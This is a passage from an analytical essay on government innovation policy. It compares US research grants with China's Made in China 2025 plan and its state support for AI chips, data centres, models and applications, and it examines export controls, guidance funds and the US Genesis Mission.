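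The effect was larger for firms that were short of money. Howell thinks the grants worked because they paid for prototypes, which let firms show investors that their ideas could work. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, she reports that a second grant of about $1 million had almost no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents. Almost 40 per cent of first-round winners never applied for the second grant. Firms that had found private investors had less reason to apply, so the government was choosing recipients of the larger grant from a weaker group.

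Other firms benefit from these grants as well. Some American states top up federal energy grants for local firms, so otherwise similar firms receive different amounts. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used these differences to estimate that for every patent a grant recipient produces, others produce three more. About 40 per cent of those spillover patents, or 30 per cent of all patents that result from a grant, are outside the United States.

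The design of a grant competition also affects its results. The US Air Force ran conventional competitions, in which officials specified the product they wanted, alongside open ones, in which firms proposed whatever they thought the Air Force could use. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found in *Opening Up Military Innovation* that open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. Conventional awards did neither, and they made firms more likely to stay dependent on the programme.

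Open calls attracted younger firms that had done less work for the military. Howell and colleagues present evidence that this does not explain the whole difference and that openness itself also helped. A detailed specification for a product that nobody has built may exclude the best way to build it.

### How far the results carry over to AI

Crowding in is the hardest result to transfer to AI. If a government that spends $5 billion a year on AI research increased that by 10 per cent, or $500 million, Moretti and colleagues' estimate implies that private spending would rise by 5 per cent. For the big technology companies, that would add about $36 billion to this year's capital spending, or over $70 for each public dollar, which is implausible. Even if only a tenth of the companies' spending counted as research, each public dollar would bring in about seven private ones. The estimate comes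 from industries where governments paid for a much larger share of the research.

Howell's results suggest the same conclusion. The grants she studied helped firms that could not otherwise afford a prototype, and the leading AI companies can afford their own. Paying for one training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 3,300 grants of $150,000. A small robotics firm that needs $150,000 to build a working arm looks much more like the firms she studied.

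Extra research funding can also raise the price of scarce inputs. Goolsbee found that some of it goes into higher pay for researchers, and this could last most of a decade, because new doctorates began to rise only seven or eight years after the funding increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured. The NIH could give a biologist another $10 million without making laboratory equipment much more expensive for everyone else, but a large purchase of AI chips or electricity would raise prices for other buyers.

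If Congress approved more civilian research money now and the historical lag held, productivity would respond between about 2034 and 2041, years after the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI. The lag may be shorter for AI, because an experiment can take days and a new method can reach millions of users within months. But faster experiments would not make Congress or the agencies spend sooner, and firms would still have to reorganise their work before productivity rose. Research money approved today seems more likely to affect how quickly AI spreads through the economy than when the first general system appears.

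The high returns to civilian research also depended on people outside the programme being able to use the results. A secret national AI project would be more like defence research, where the long-run effect on productivity is uncertain. The project might still reach its own goal sooner, as NASA did.

The Air Force result is probably the most applicable, because nobody can yet write a specification for transformative AI. But the Air Force gave its awards to small firms with many different proposals, and a government cannot divide one giant training run among hundreds of firms. It could instead let outside researchers propose smaller experiments to run on public chips.

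## Scorecards, firm data and a field experiment on Chinese state support

The American studies are mostly about research money. China supports whole industries, from research to factories and sales, and its best-known plan for doing so is Made in China 2025. When the government announced it in May 2015, China was the world's largest manufacturer, but officials considered its industry "large but not strong". The plan covers ten sectors: information technology (including chips), machine tools and robotics, aircraft and space equipment, ships and offshore engineering, railway equipment, electric and other energy-saving vehicles, electrical equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and biopharmaceuticals and medical devices.

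### The targets and the tools

An advisory body's 2015 "Green Book" contained over 250 targets for the plan, according to Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*. Some targets were shares of the world market, some were localisation rates, and others were products that Chinese firms should learn to make, such as a narrow-body airliner. The government calls the Green Book non-binding, but a vice premier publicly endorsed it.

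Forty-eight academics and over 400 people from industry advised on the targets. In shipbuilding and high-speed rail, they mostly followed growth that was already under way. Elsewhere, officials probably raised the targets to fit political goals, such as 70 per cent self-sufficiency in basic components and materials across the economy.

The state has used nearly every instrument it has. Blaugher and colleagues list barriers to foreign entry, subsidies, tax breaks, pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, equity stakes through guidance funds, and purchasing by the government and state-owned companies. Much of the financial support is indirect. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) report in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* that tax benefits for innovation grew by an average of 28.8 per cent a year between 2018 and 2022, and that investment through guidance funds increased more than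 fivefold between 2015 and 2020.

Beijing largely stopped using the name "Made in China 2025" in 2018, after the United States put tariffs on products it linked to the plan. Most of the policies continued under other names, so it is hard to say when the plan ended or which support belongs to it.

### Two American scorecards

Two American organisations commissioned detailed scorecards as the ten years ended. Blaugher and colleagues wrote theirs as staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the congressional body that called for a Manhattan Project-style AI programme in 2024. Boullenois and colleagues at Rhodium Group, a research firm, wrote theirs for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American business. Neither client is neutral, because the Commission wants Washington to compete harder with China and many of the Chamber's members have Chinese rivals. But both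 scorecards report many failures as well as successes.

The Commission's staff found that China had broadly met its targets in about half the sectors. It met most of them in electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and biopharmaceuticals and medical devices. It fell short in aircraft, new materials and chips, where a few foreign companies control the specialised knowledge and a newcomer has to invest heavily before it can sell anything. Even where China missed its targets, its industries often grew a great deal. For example, it did not reach its export goals for railway equipment, but it is now a world leader in that industry. Across the ten sectors, firms based in China accounted for nearly a quarter of the growth in world exports between 2015 and 2023.

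However, the staff themselves say that earlier state support had already put China on track to dominate ships and electrical equipment before 2015. Made in China 2025 itself might therefore have made the difference in only the other three successes.

Boullenois and colleagues judged the plan by four broader measures: whether China had become less dependent on imports, less dependent on foreign firms, more competitive abroad and more technologically advanced. They found large gains on all four, but China still relies heavily on foreign companies for cutting-edge chips, commercial aircraft, high-end machine tools and some drugs. Biopharmaceuticals therefore count as a success on the Commission's scorecard but partly as a weakness on Rhodium's.

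They measured imports and foreign firms separately because China reduced some imports by pressing foreign companies to make the product in China. Local production creates Chinese jobs and factories, but the foreign company still owns the technology, and some companies have kept their most advanced work outside China.

Chinese firms advanced most where production needed a lot of capital, where the home market was large, or where no company yet led the industry worldwide. The last pattern suggests that a state may have a better chance in a young industry than in an old one like aircraft. But young industries also tend to grow quickly without help, so officials can more easily take credit for their growth.

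Much of the progress was still catch-up. In Rhodium's survey, 62 per cent of foreign firms expected their Chinese competitors to draw level within five to ten years.

### What happened to the firms

Neither scorecard has a counterfactual. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, tried to provide one by comparing companies within China. The government never published a list of the firms it supported, so Branstetter and Li searched the annual reports of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for the plan's name. Firms that mentioned the plan generally expected to benefit. The study compared 718 manufacturers that mentioned it with 939 that did not, using data from 2011 to 2018.

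Their difference-in-differences estimates adjust for firms' size, for permanent differences between firms, and for anything that affected all firms in a given year. The main ones were:

| Outcome | Supported firms compared with the others | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation subsidies | About 20 per cent more | Yes |
| Total subsidies | About 10 per cent less | No |
| Research spending as a share of sales | 0.45 percentage points more | Yes |
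| Chinese and US patents | Slightly more | No |
| Sales per worker | About 3 per cent less | No |
| Total factor productivity | About 1 per cent more | No |

The supported firms received more subsidies for innovation but no clear increase in total subsidies. The plan may therefore have changed the purpose of their subsidies without increasing the total, according to *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief from Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy.

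The increase in research intensity is sizeable, since the average firm spent only 3.9 per cent of its sales on research. But some of the increase may be other spending relabelled as research. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) cites a study of another Chinese programme, which cut taxes for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. A substantial part of the research spending those firms reported had been relabelled in this way.

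The productivity result is weaker evidence against the plan than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval implied by the standard error runs from a loss of about 2 per cent to a gain of nearly 5 per cent. The plan could have raised productivity by a valuable 3 or 4 per cent without producing a statistically significant result.

The patent result is the least reliable. Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the policy, but the supported firms' patenting was already growing faster before they joined. Officials had asked applicants for evidence of their intellectual property, so they tended to pick firms that patented a lot. This bias should make the plan look better than it was, but the main estimate still shows no clear gain. A different statistical model, which drops firms with no patents, shows Chinese patents rising by about a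 quarter, but it has the same bias.

Branstetter and Li got broadly the same results when they extended the data to 2021. In the version they published in 2024, they also counted European patents and found no clear gain in those either.

### How both findings can be true

A country can win market share by building more factories than anyone else, even if each factory produces no more with the same workers and machines. Shipbuilding, one of the Commission's successes, seems to be a case of this kind of growth, which changes where ships are built but doesn't bring better ships sooner. *China's Industrial Policy*, by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, used data on shipyards around the world and found that Chinese support dramatically increased investment, the number of new shipbuilders and China's share of the world market. The support also left the industry fragmented, with more yards standing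 idle. According to Branstetter and colleagues, the same research found little increase in innovation or long-term profits.

The firm study also has a problem with its comparison group, because those firms had state support too. If subsidies raised productivity by 5 per cent in both groups, the study would find no effect. Branstetter and Li's estimates therefore measure what Made in China 2025 added in an economy where almost every listed company already received subsidies, not what Chinese industrial policy achieved as a whole. Spillovers also shrink the measured difference, because a supported firm that develops a cheaper battery helps carmakers in the comparison group.

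Some of China's most successful companies are missing from the data, including Huawei, which is not listed on a stock exchange. Boullenois and colleagues found that newer Chinese firms took market share from established foreign ones in every targeted sector, but Branstetter and Li could use only firms with records from before the support began.

The data may also end too early. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's American study, productivity rose 8 to 15 years after Congress approved more research money. On that timetable, a plan announced in 2015 would not have raised productivity until at least 2023.

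These limits mean there could be a benefit, but they are not evidence of one. The growth on the scorecards had other possible causes, including older subsidies and a very large home market. Boullenois and colleagues also report that growth in China's total factor productivity stagnated over the decade. Many other things affect productivity growth, but the stagnation makes a large hidden gain less likely.

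### Which firms get the subsidies

Part of the explanation may be who receives the money. Chinese listed companies have had to disclose their cash subsidies since 2007, and the total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. Branstetter and colleagues used BERT, a language model from Google, to sort the subsidies by purpose, then looked at which firms received more and what happened to them afterwards.

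Larger and more profitable firms received more subsidy money. But among firms of similar size and profit, the money tended to go to less productive ones, whose productivity then fell very slightly further. Subsidies labelled as support for research had no clear effect on productivity. More surprisingly, they had no clear effect on research spending either, whereas Branstetter and Li found that Made in China 2025 firms did more research for their size. Employment rose in the year a firm received a subsidy and fell the next year, so some firms may have hired workers to qualify.

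Interviews in three eastern cities suggest why the labels mean so little. Firms increasingly rely on brokers, who find suitable subsidies, fill in the forms and take a percentage if the application succeeds. Managers may barely know what a programme was meant to achieve. A firm can also claim a research subsidy for a project it would have funded anyway, in which case the subsidy leads to no extra research.

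These are correlations, and the researchers call their work largely descriptive. If officials subsidize struggling firms, those firms will be less productive before the subsidy and may remain so afterward, even if the subsidy helps.

Innofund, a Chinese grant scheme for small technology firms, offers a better test. Branstetter and colleagues describe findings from two groups of researchers. One group compared funded firms with similar unfunded ones and found that the grants led to more patents, exports and sales of new products. The other used the fund's internal records to compare firms close to the cut-off for funding, and found no effect on survival, patents or venture capital. The second result deserves more weight because the method is more reliable. Howell used the same method on American energy grants and found large benefits, so grants to small firms evidently do not work equally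 well everywhere.

### What the support costs

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates that Chinese industrial policy costs about 4 per cent of GDP a year, and that it cost 4.4 per cent in 2023. The estimate includes cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap loans and cheap land, and draws on company accounts and the land registry. Tax benefits make up a growing share of the total. Stanford SCCEI reports that other estimates range from 1.7 to 5 per cent of GDP.

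By the IMF paper's figures, China spends about ten times as large a share of GDP each year as the US spent on Apollo at its peak, though China spreads the money over many industries. The four instruments leave out government purchasing and the stakes that guidance funds buy, so the full cost is higher.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues also estimated that industrial policy lowers China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 per cent because it puts labour and capital in the wrong places. In such models, an economy produces most when the last worker or machine adds the same value in every industry. A subsidy encourages an industry to expand past that point, while trade and regulatory barriers tend to hold production down.

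A small example shows how the loss arises. Suppose that two equally good industries each produce the square root of the capital they use. If they share 100 units of capital equally, their total output is:

√50 + √50 = 14.14

The government then gives the first industry a subsidy worth 36 per cent of its sales. That industry bids capital away from the second until it has 65 units, and total output becomes:

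√65 + √35 = 13.98

The economy now produces about 1.2 per cent less from the same capital. The loss also grows faster than the distortion. Moving 10 units of capital into the favoured industry lowers output by 0.5 per cent, but moving 20 units lowers it by 2.1 per cent.

The two IMF figures should not be added together, because most of the 4 per cent is a transfer from taxpayers to firms, while the 1.2 per cent is lost output. The productivity loss also covers only misallocation, and a subsidy could still raise output by moving capital into an industry with large spillovers. Gains from learning and invention would therefore have to make up for the estimated loss. Branstetter and Li's results give little sign that the listed firms had achieved this by 2021.

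### The state as venture capitalist

Guidance funds could in principle choose companies better than a subsidy office, because a fund that owns part of a company gains when the company does well. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,863 of these funds, which had total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023.

A government agency usually runs each fund and decides what to buy. The other partners are supposed to bring in outside money, but many of them are state-owned companies or state banks, so the funds attract less private capital than their size suggests. Almost three-quarters of the money reaches companies through other funds, which makes the money hard to trace. Officials have a lot of discretion, which creates opportunities for corruption.

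Many funds face pressure or formal requirements to invest locally, which encourages cities to back the same industries. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* reports that firms have lower revenues, profits and productivity in cities that copy other cities' industrial policies. Governments set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018 but 115 a year after that, as the economy weakened and regulators tightened the rules.

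Between 2000 and 2023 the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms. These include any company whose registered business mentions terms such as big data, robotics or automation, so the total is much more than China's public investment in AI models.

Beraja and colleagues measured these firms' progress by the software they produced. At the time of investment, the firms that private funds chose had produced about three times as much software as those that government funds chose. The government's firms then grew faster, by around 500 per cent, but from a lower base. For example, a firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 per cent, but adds fewer than half as many products as one that grows by 400 per cent, from 6 to 30. The privately backed firms still had higher total output in 2023. Even so, the government's record is better than one would expect if officials were simply wasting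 the money or giving it to friends.

Of the AI firms, 4,115 received money from both the government and private investors, and the government invested first in about 71 per cent of them. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company itself than when the state's money had come through another fund. This difference was larger for companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors value the government's choice more than its money, perhaps because they learn from it which companies will suit future government policy.

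The order of investment does not prove that state investment caused private investment. Government funds may buy in earlier, and private investors might have found the same companies on their own a year or two later. Officials may invest directly in the companies they know best, which would attract private money anyway. And if private investors are following political favour, they may put more money into well-connected companies without bringing better AI any sooner. The data have no funding cut-off that would let researchers separate these explanations. The 71 per cent figure also excludes the 5,508 AI firms, more than half of those with state backing, that had no private fund as an investor.

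### Whether private fund managers want the state's money

In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) used a field experiment to study whether private fund managers like having the state among their investors. These managers raise money from outside investors and choose which start-ups to put it into.

The researchers worked with a company that serves the Chinese venture capital industry to show managers profiles of imaginary investors and ask for ratings. They randomly varied each profile's features, including whether the investor had government ties. State investors were therefore no larger or more experienced on average than private ones, so a difference in ratings had to come from the government ties themselves. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers promised to use the ratings to match them with real investors.

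On average, private managers preferred investors without government ties, and the main reason seemed to be that they expected political interference in their decisions. This preference was strongest among the best-performing firms and absent among managers of state-owned firms.

This is compatible with private funds following the state into AI companies. A manager may be happy to buy shares in a start-up that officials have endorsed but not want those officials to have a say in the fund. But it points to a weakness in guidance funds, which place most of their money through other funds. If the best managers turn down state money whenever they can, it will tend to go to managers with fewer alternatives, who may be worse at finding promising technology.

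The experiment measured managers' preferences, but a manager who dislikes state money may still take it when no other money is available. That is most likely in China's poorer provinces, where Beraja and colleagues found many government funds and very few private ones. Public money is also more likely to support investment there that would not otherwise have happened, because good companies have fewer other sources of funding.

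## China's state support for AI and what it has produced

Chinese leaders leave AI mostly to private firms. According to DiPippo and colleagues, the leadership prefers state-owned companies for capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries near the start of the supply chain, and steers private firms in AI, electric vehicles and biotechnology through incentives, official designations and political oversight. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, likewise finds that state support for AI concentrates on the lower layers of the technology, such as chips, rather than on models and applications.

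### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

China's central government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, aiming to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how officials carried it out. The science ministry coordinated the work, while provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and used generous subsidies to compete for companies and researchers. The government needed few new financial tools because it could redirect existing guidance funds towards AI.

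China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. The plan came out in the second half of 2017, so it cannot explain the whole increase.

Officials at the time thought of AI as face recognition, speech recognition and industrial automation, and Chinese firms came to dominate the world market for face recognition. But ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that Chinese firms had fallen behind in language models, after five years of heavy investment. The state may have caused some of the delay. From 2020 regulators fined and investigated the country's biggest technology companies. In April 2023 they drafted a rule that would have made AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output. They softened it within three months, after companies and scholars objected.

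The current policy puts more weight on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy for six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. It told ministries and local governments to support the policy with public purchasing, state investment, a national computing network and help for open-source projects.

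The Communist Party then built AI Plus into its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, as Kong and Li (2026) describe in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*. In the plan itself, published in March 2026, the leadership also promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes factories, hospitals and government offices more productive. He said they are not trying to build AGI, although some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about doing so. If he is right, comparing the best Chinese and American models judges China against a goal its government has not set. Spreading AI through the economy faster could still bring large economic effects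 sooner. But AI Plus also supports frontier work, including new model designs and very large computing clusters.

### Where the money comes from

Private investors were leaving Chinese venture capital as AI began to need more money. Foreign investors took part in 54.8 per cent of deals by value in 2018 but only about 20 per cent in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Tension with the United States drove many of them away. Beijing's financial rules and its crackdown on technology companies also reduced private funding. By 2024 state-owned investors supplied 82 per cent of the new money going into Chinese venture funds. Some of that public money replaced private money that the government had driven out, so not all of it was additional funding.

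In January 2025 two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for young AI companies. Less than a year later the government launched a national venture capital guidance fund with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). Chan gives the size of this fund as $138 billion, which is close to the trillion yuan that officials hope to draw in from regional governments and private investors. Headline totals can therefore be about ten times what the central government has put in.

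Wang found that the local officials who help invest China's state funds change posts every three to five years and want results they can show by then, even though the funds are meant to have horizons of 15 to 20 years. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as a date for listing its shares. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Such terms suit a firm improving a proven product better than one trying something that may take ten years to work.

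### Chips

State support for chips began well before the AI plan. In 2014 the government set a goal for China to lead every major part of the industry by 2030 and created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, totalled 687 billion yuan, or about $98 billion. State-led investment in chips from all sources had passed $150 billion by 2024. The results were disappointing for years, and in 2020 China made only 16.6 per cent of the chips it used, against a goal of 50 per cent.

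Chinese firms have since gained market share quickly in AI chips. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market before 2023, according to Chan, and Chinese makers had 41 per cent by 2025. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) cites data from the research firm IDC showing that Nvidia's share had fallen to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's had risen to 28 per cent. Huawei and the next four Chinese suppliers together had about 47 per cent.

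Other estimates of Nvidia's share are much lower. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese makers will take nearly 90 per cent of the high-end market this year. Nvidia's chief executive said in May that his company's share was zero. He may have meant only official sales, and IDC did not specify whether its count included smuggled chips. IDC's shipment data are the better guide to what Chinese buyers have received, because TrendForce's figure is a forecast and covers only part of the market.

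None of these shares accounts for differences in chip performance. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's best, and Huawei makes up for this by linking large numbers of them. The main obstacle is manufacturing. Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so it has to expose each wafer several times with older machines. This raises costs and produces more defective chips. SMIC gets far fewer working chips per wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

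Memory has been another weak point. According to an analysis in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), Huawei was still relying on stockpiles of foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Output is nevertheless growing. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The memory maker CXMT's revenue was about seven times what it had been a year earlier, though a memory shortage had also pushed up prices. State support has helped to produce a large chip industry, much larger than China had in 2020, but its chips are still behind the frontier.

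### Power and data centres

RAND, in a 2025 study of Chinese AI policy led by Chan, thinks state support can help most with electricity, chips and training people. The state can build power supply quickly, and it encourages data centres to move to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. Cheap power partly makes up for weaker chips, because Huawei's large systems use more electricity than comparable American ones for the same work. It is hard to say how much this has helped Chinese AI, since China would have expanded its grid for factories and electric cars anyway.

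Chinese officials conceived "East Data, West Compute", a policy of moving computing to the country's west, in 2020, according to Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). In 2021, China's planning commission began a project to join data centres into a national computing network, according to MERICS.

Local governments did not follow the design closely. Developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Wang reports that many centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that more than 100 projects have been scrapped. Chan adds in *China's AI industrial policy* (2025) that some centres were badly built and that China still had far less computing capacity than the United States.

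China therefore had idle data centres while its best AI developers were short of chips. Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) call the allocation of AI chips among companies inefficient in the RAND study *Full Stack*. A chip does little for AI progress if a city buys it for a centre that few developers want to use. A centre running at 25 per cent of capacity needs four chips to do the work of one fully used chip, so the number of chips installed overstates how much usable computing power the state has added. The planning commission has since tightened its approval rules for new centres.

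### Models

The state has played a smaller part in building models. Local governments have set up laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, that do basic research, write technical standards and train researchers. Some developers also get subsidised computing. But Chan and colleagues attribute most of the industry's growth to innovation at private technology firms.

Those firms have much less money than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese developers have responded by finding ways to use less computing. Many Chinese models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek also designed a version of attention, the operation by which a model relates different parts of a text, that needs less computation.

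Chinese models remain a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind. Chinese companies make many of the most popular open-weight models, but the estimate covers all countries, so it is only a rough guide to China. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026 that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap may differ in other kinds of work.

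A constant lag in months can also mean a widening gap in ability if progress in the leading models speeds up. Some Chinese developers have kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large-scale attempts to distil their models. Chan does not think distillation explains all of China's progress, because Chinese researchers have published real advances that American researchers recognise.

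Those publications, and the models that anyone can download, may be Chinese AI's largest contribution to faster progress worldwide. A developer in another country can adapt a Chinese model or copy a cheaper training method without paying to rediscover it. The State Council encourages such sharing and has suggested that universities give students credit for open-source work. But companies have their own reasons to publish. Free models attract developers who might otherwise never have tried a Chinese product.

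### Applications

The AI Plus targets may be easier to reach than they look. The 70 and 90 per cent figures cover AI agents together with smart devices, and the State Council counts AI-equipped phones, cars and home appliances as smart devices. China could get much of the way to the targets as people replace old phones. In manufacturing, officials plan to choose 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to CSET's translation of *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. Choosing these firms would provide little evidence of how well others use AI.

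Use of AI models in China was already rising very fast before AI Plus. In the first half of 2025, models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), nearly five times the total for all of 2024. Wang attributes much of the growth to a price war among developers, which cut the cost of using their models by more than 90 per cent. Any evaluation of AI Plus will have to separate its effect from the growth that was already under way.

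Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) judges China dominant in connected devices, and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in digital applications and services. This fits Beijing's emphasis on the physical uses of AI, including robots. It also fits China's existing strengths, since its factories were making much of the world's electronics long before 2017.

### What DeepSeek owes to the state

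DeepSeek's R1 model is the best test of how much credit the state deserves, because DeepSeek got close to the frontier with little direct state help. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early research. According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders seemed surprised by R1 when it came out in January 2025. After R1 succeeded, the leaders invited top AI developers to high-level Party meetings and urged local governments to use AI more widely.

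DeepSeek still benefited from state spending and policy. University enrolment in China grew more than fivefold after 1999, and Chinese researchers became a large presence at the leading AI conferences. Censorship and regulation also kept most Western competitors out of the home market. This support is much broader than a national technology strategy, and a company could have benefited from it even if China had had no AI plan. R1 is therefore good evidence for the value of training engineers but weak evidence for the value of targeting AI.

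The state's contribution to later models is harder to judge. Huawei's engineers helped DeepSeek prepare V4, released in April 2026, and DeepSeek runs the model on Huawei chips, so the chip programme may have contributed to V4's success. State investors have also led some of the largest funding rounds at other AI companies, so DeepSeek's early history is a poor guide to the whole industry. Without targeted state support, China would probably still have had competitive models by 2025, but with fewer companies making them and a weaker supply of domestic chips.

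DiPippo and colleagues similarly think that Chinese technology policy in general has sped up production and adoption once a technology was commercially viable, especially where companies learn by making large quantities. They also warn that the Chinese government often adds support in industries that are already doing well.

### How export controls confuse the evidence

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, after earlier measures against Huawei. Because these controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power, the state's record in AI models looks worse than it otherwise would. Its record in chips looks better, since Chinese chipmakers no longer face their strongest competitor in the domestic market.

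The size of the first effect has changed over time. Singer and Sheehan think the original controls did only modest damage, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Chan thinks the controls have since slowed Chinese AI by making large-scale computing harder to get. A visitor writing in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls the shortage of computing "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

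IDC's shipment data give a sense of the second effect. Working back from its growth rates gives approximate figures for the previous year:

| AI chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | Just over 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All makers | 1.90 million | 2.01 million |
| Huawei's share | About 16% | 28% |

If Nvidia had shipped as many chips in 2026 as in 2025 and everyone else's sales had stayed the same, Huawei's share would have been about 22.5 per cent. Nearly half of Huawei's gain in share therefore came from Nvidia selling less. The true proportion is probably higher, because Huawei would have sold fewer chips if its customers had been free to choose Nvidia's. The total market grew by only about 5 per cent, so Chinese developers mostly replaced one supplier's chips with another's and got few additional ones.

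Beijing is responsible for some of Nvidia's decline. It makes companies seek approval to import the Nvidia chips that American rules still allow. It has also reportedly told companies to buy domestic chips and equipment even when foreign products are better, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* from CSIS, an American research institute. Such a mandate gives Huawei sales and experience, but it slows AI developers that have to use weaker chips.

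The controls also changed Chinese policy. CSIS regards faster adoption of domestic products as their main effect. The German broadcaster DW reports that Beijing has put hundreds of billions of dollars into chip production since 2022. Some of that spending would not have happened without the controls, and the controls would have been different if China had not been trying to catch up. Comparing Chinese chipmaking before and after 2022 therefore measures the joint effect of two governments' policies. A better comparison would need a similar country with the same subsidies and free access to Nvidia's chips, and there isn't one.

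### Waste, or the price of the method

About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or cancelled their registration in the past two years. Some Chinese investors see this as a sign of a bubble, in which each investor hopes to sell an overpriced company to the next before funding stops. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 per cent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, who runs the technology company Baidu, called this a significant waste of resources, "particularly computing power".

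Wang thinks much of the waste is part of how the policy works. When Beijing names a priority, local governments and private investors crowd into it, prices collapse and most of the companies fail. The survivors have low costs and can sell abroad. She compares AI with electric vehicles, where 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed. One survivor, BYD, overtook Tesla in 2025 as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars. DiPippo and colleagues also suggest that what Beijing now calls waste may be part of the competition that made its firms strong.

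This defence is reasonable for some failures, since Arrow's argument for trying several approaches applies here too. But people could use it to excuse almost any loss in an industry that later does well. It also relies on examples from industries that succeeded. Chips had generous state support too, but after six years of the Big Fund China was still far below its target. BYD's success also doesn't show that 400 failures were necessary, since 50 might have produced the same competition.

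Another weakness of the comparison with cars is that export controls limit the supply of AI chips, while batteries and steel were available to anyone who wanted to start a car company. A better developer cannot use a chip that is training one of many similar language models or sitting idle in a half-empty data centre. Duplication therefore probably does more harm in AI than it did in electric vehicles, at least until Chinese factories can make enough good chips.

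China's leadership has decided that there are too many local subsidy races and duplicate projects. It is trying to curb them by setting common rules for the whole country, though Wang sees few results so far. DiPippo and colleagues cite research finding that centralisation under Xi has made local officials more obedient but less willing to experiment, at a measurable economic cost. Officials can easily cancel an empty data centre, but they will find it much harder to tell which of several similar AI companies deserves to survive. DeepSeek's success, for example, seems to have surprised them.

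## State AI programmes outside China

The US government has mostly let investors decide which AI developers to fund. Its main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, pays scientists to use AI in their research and does not try to build a more capable general model. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, a year after a congressional commission had recommended a very different programme.

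### The Genesis Mission

The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI as the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commission left the details to the executive branch. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies.

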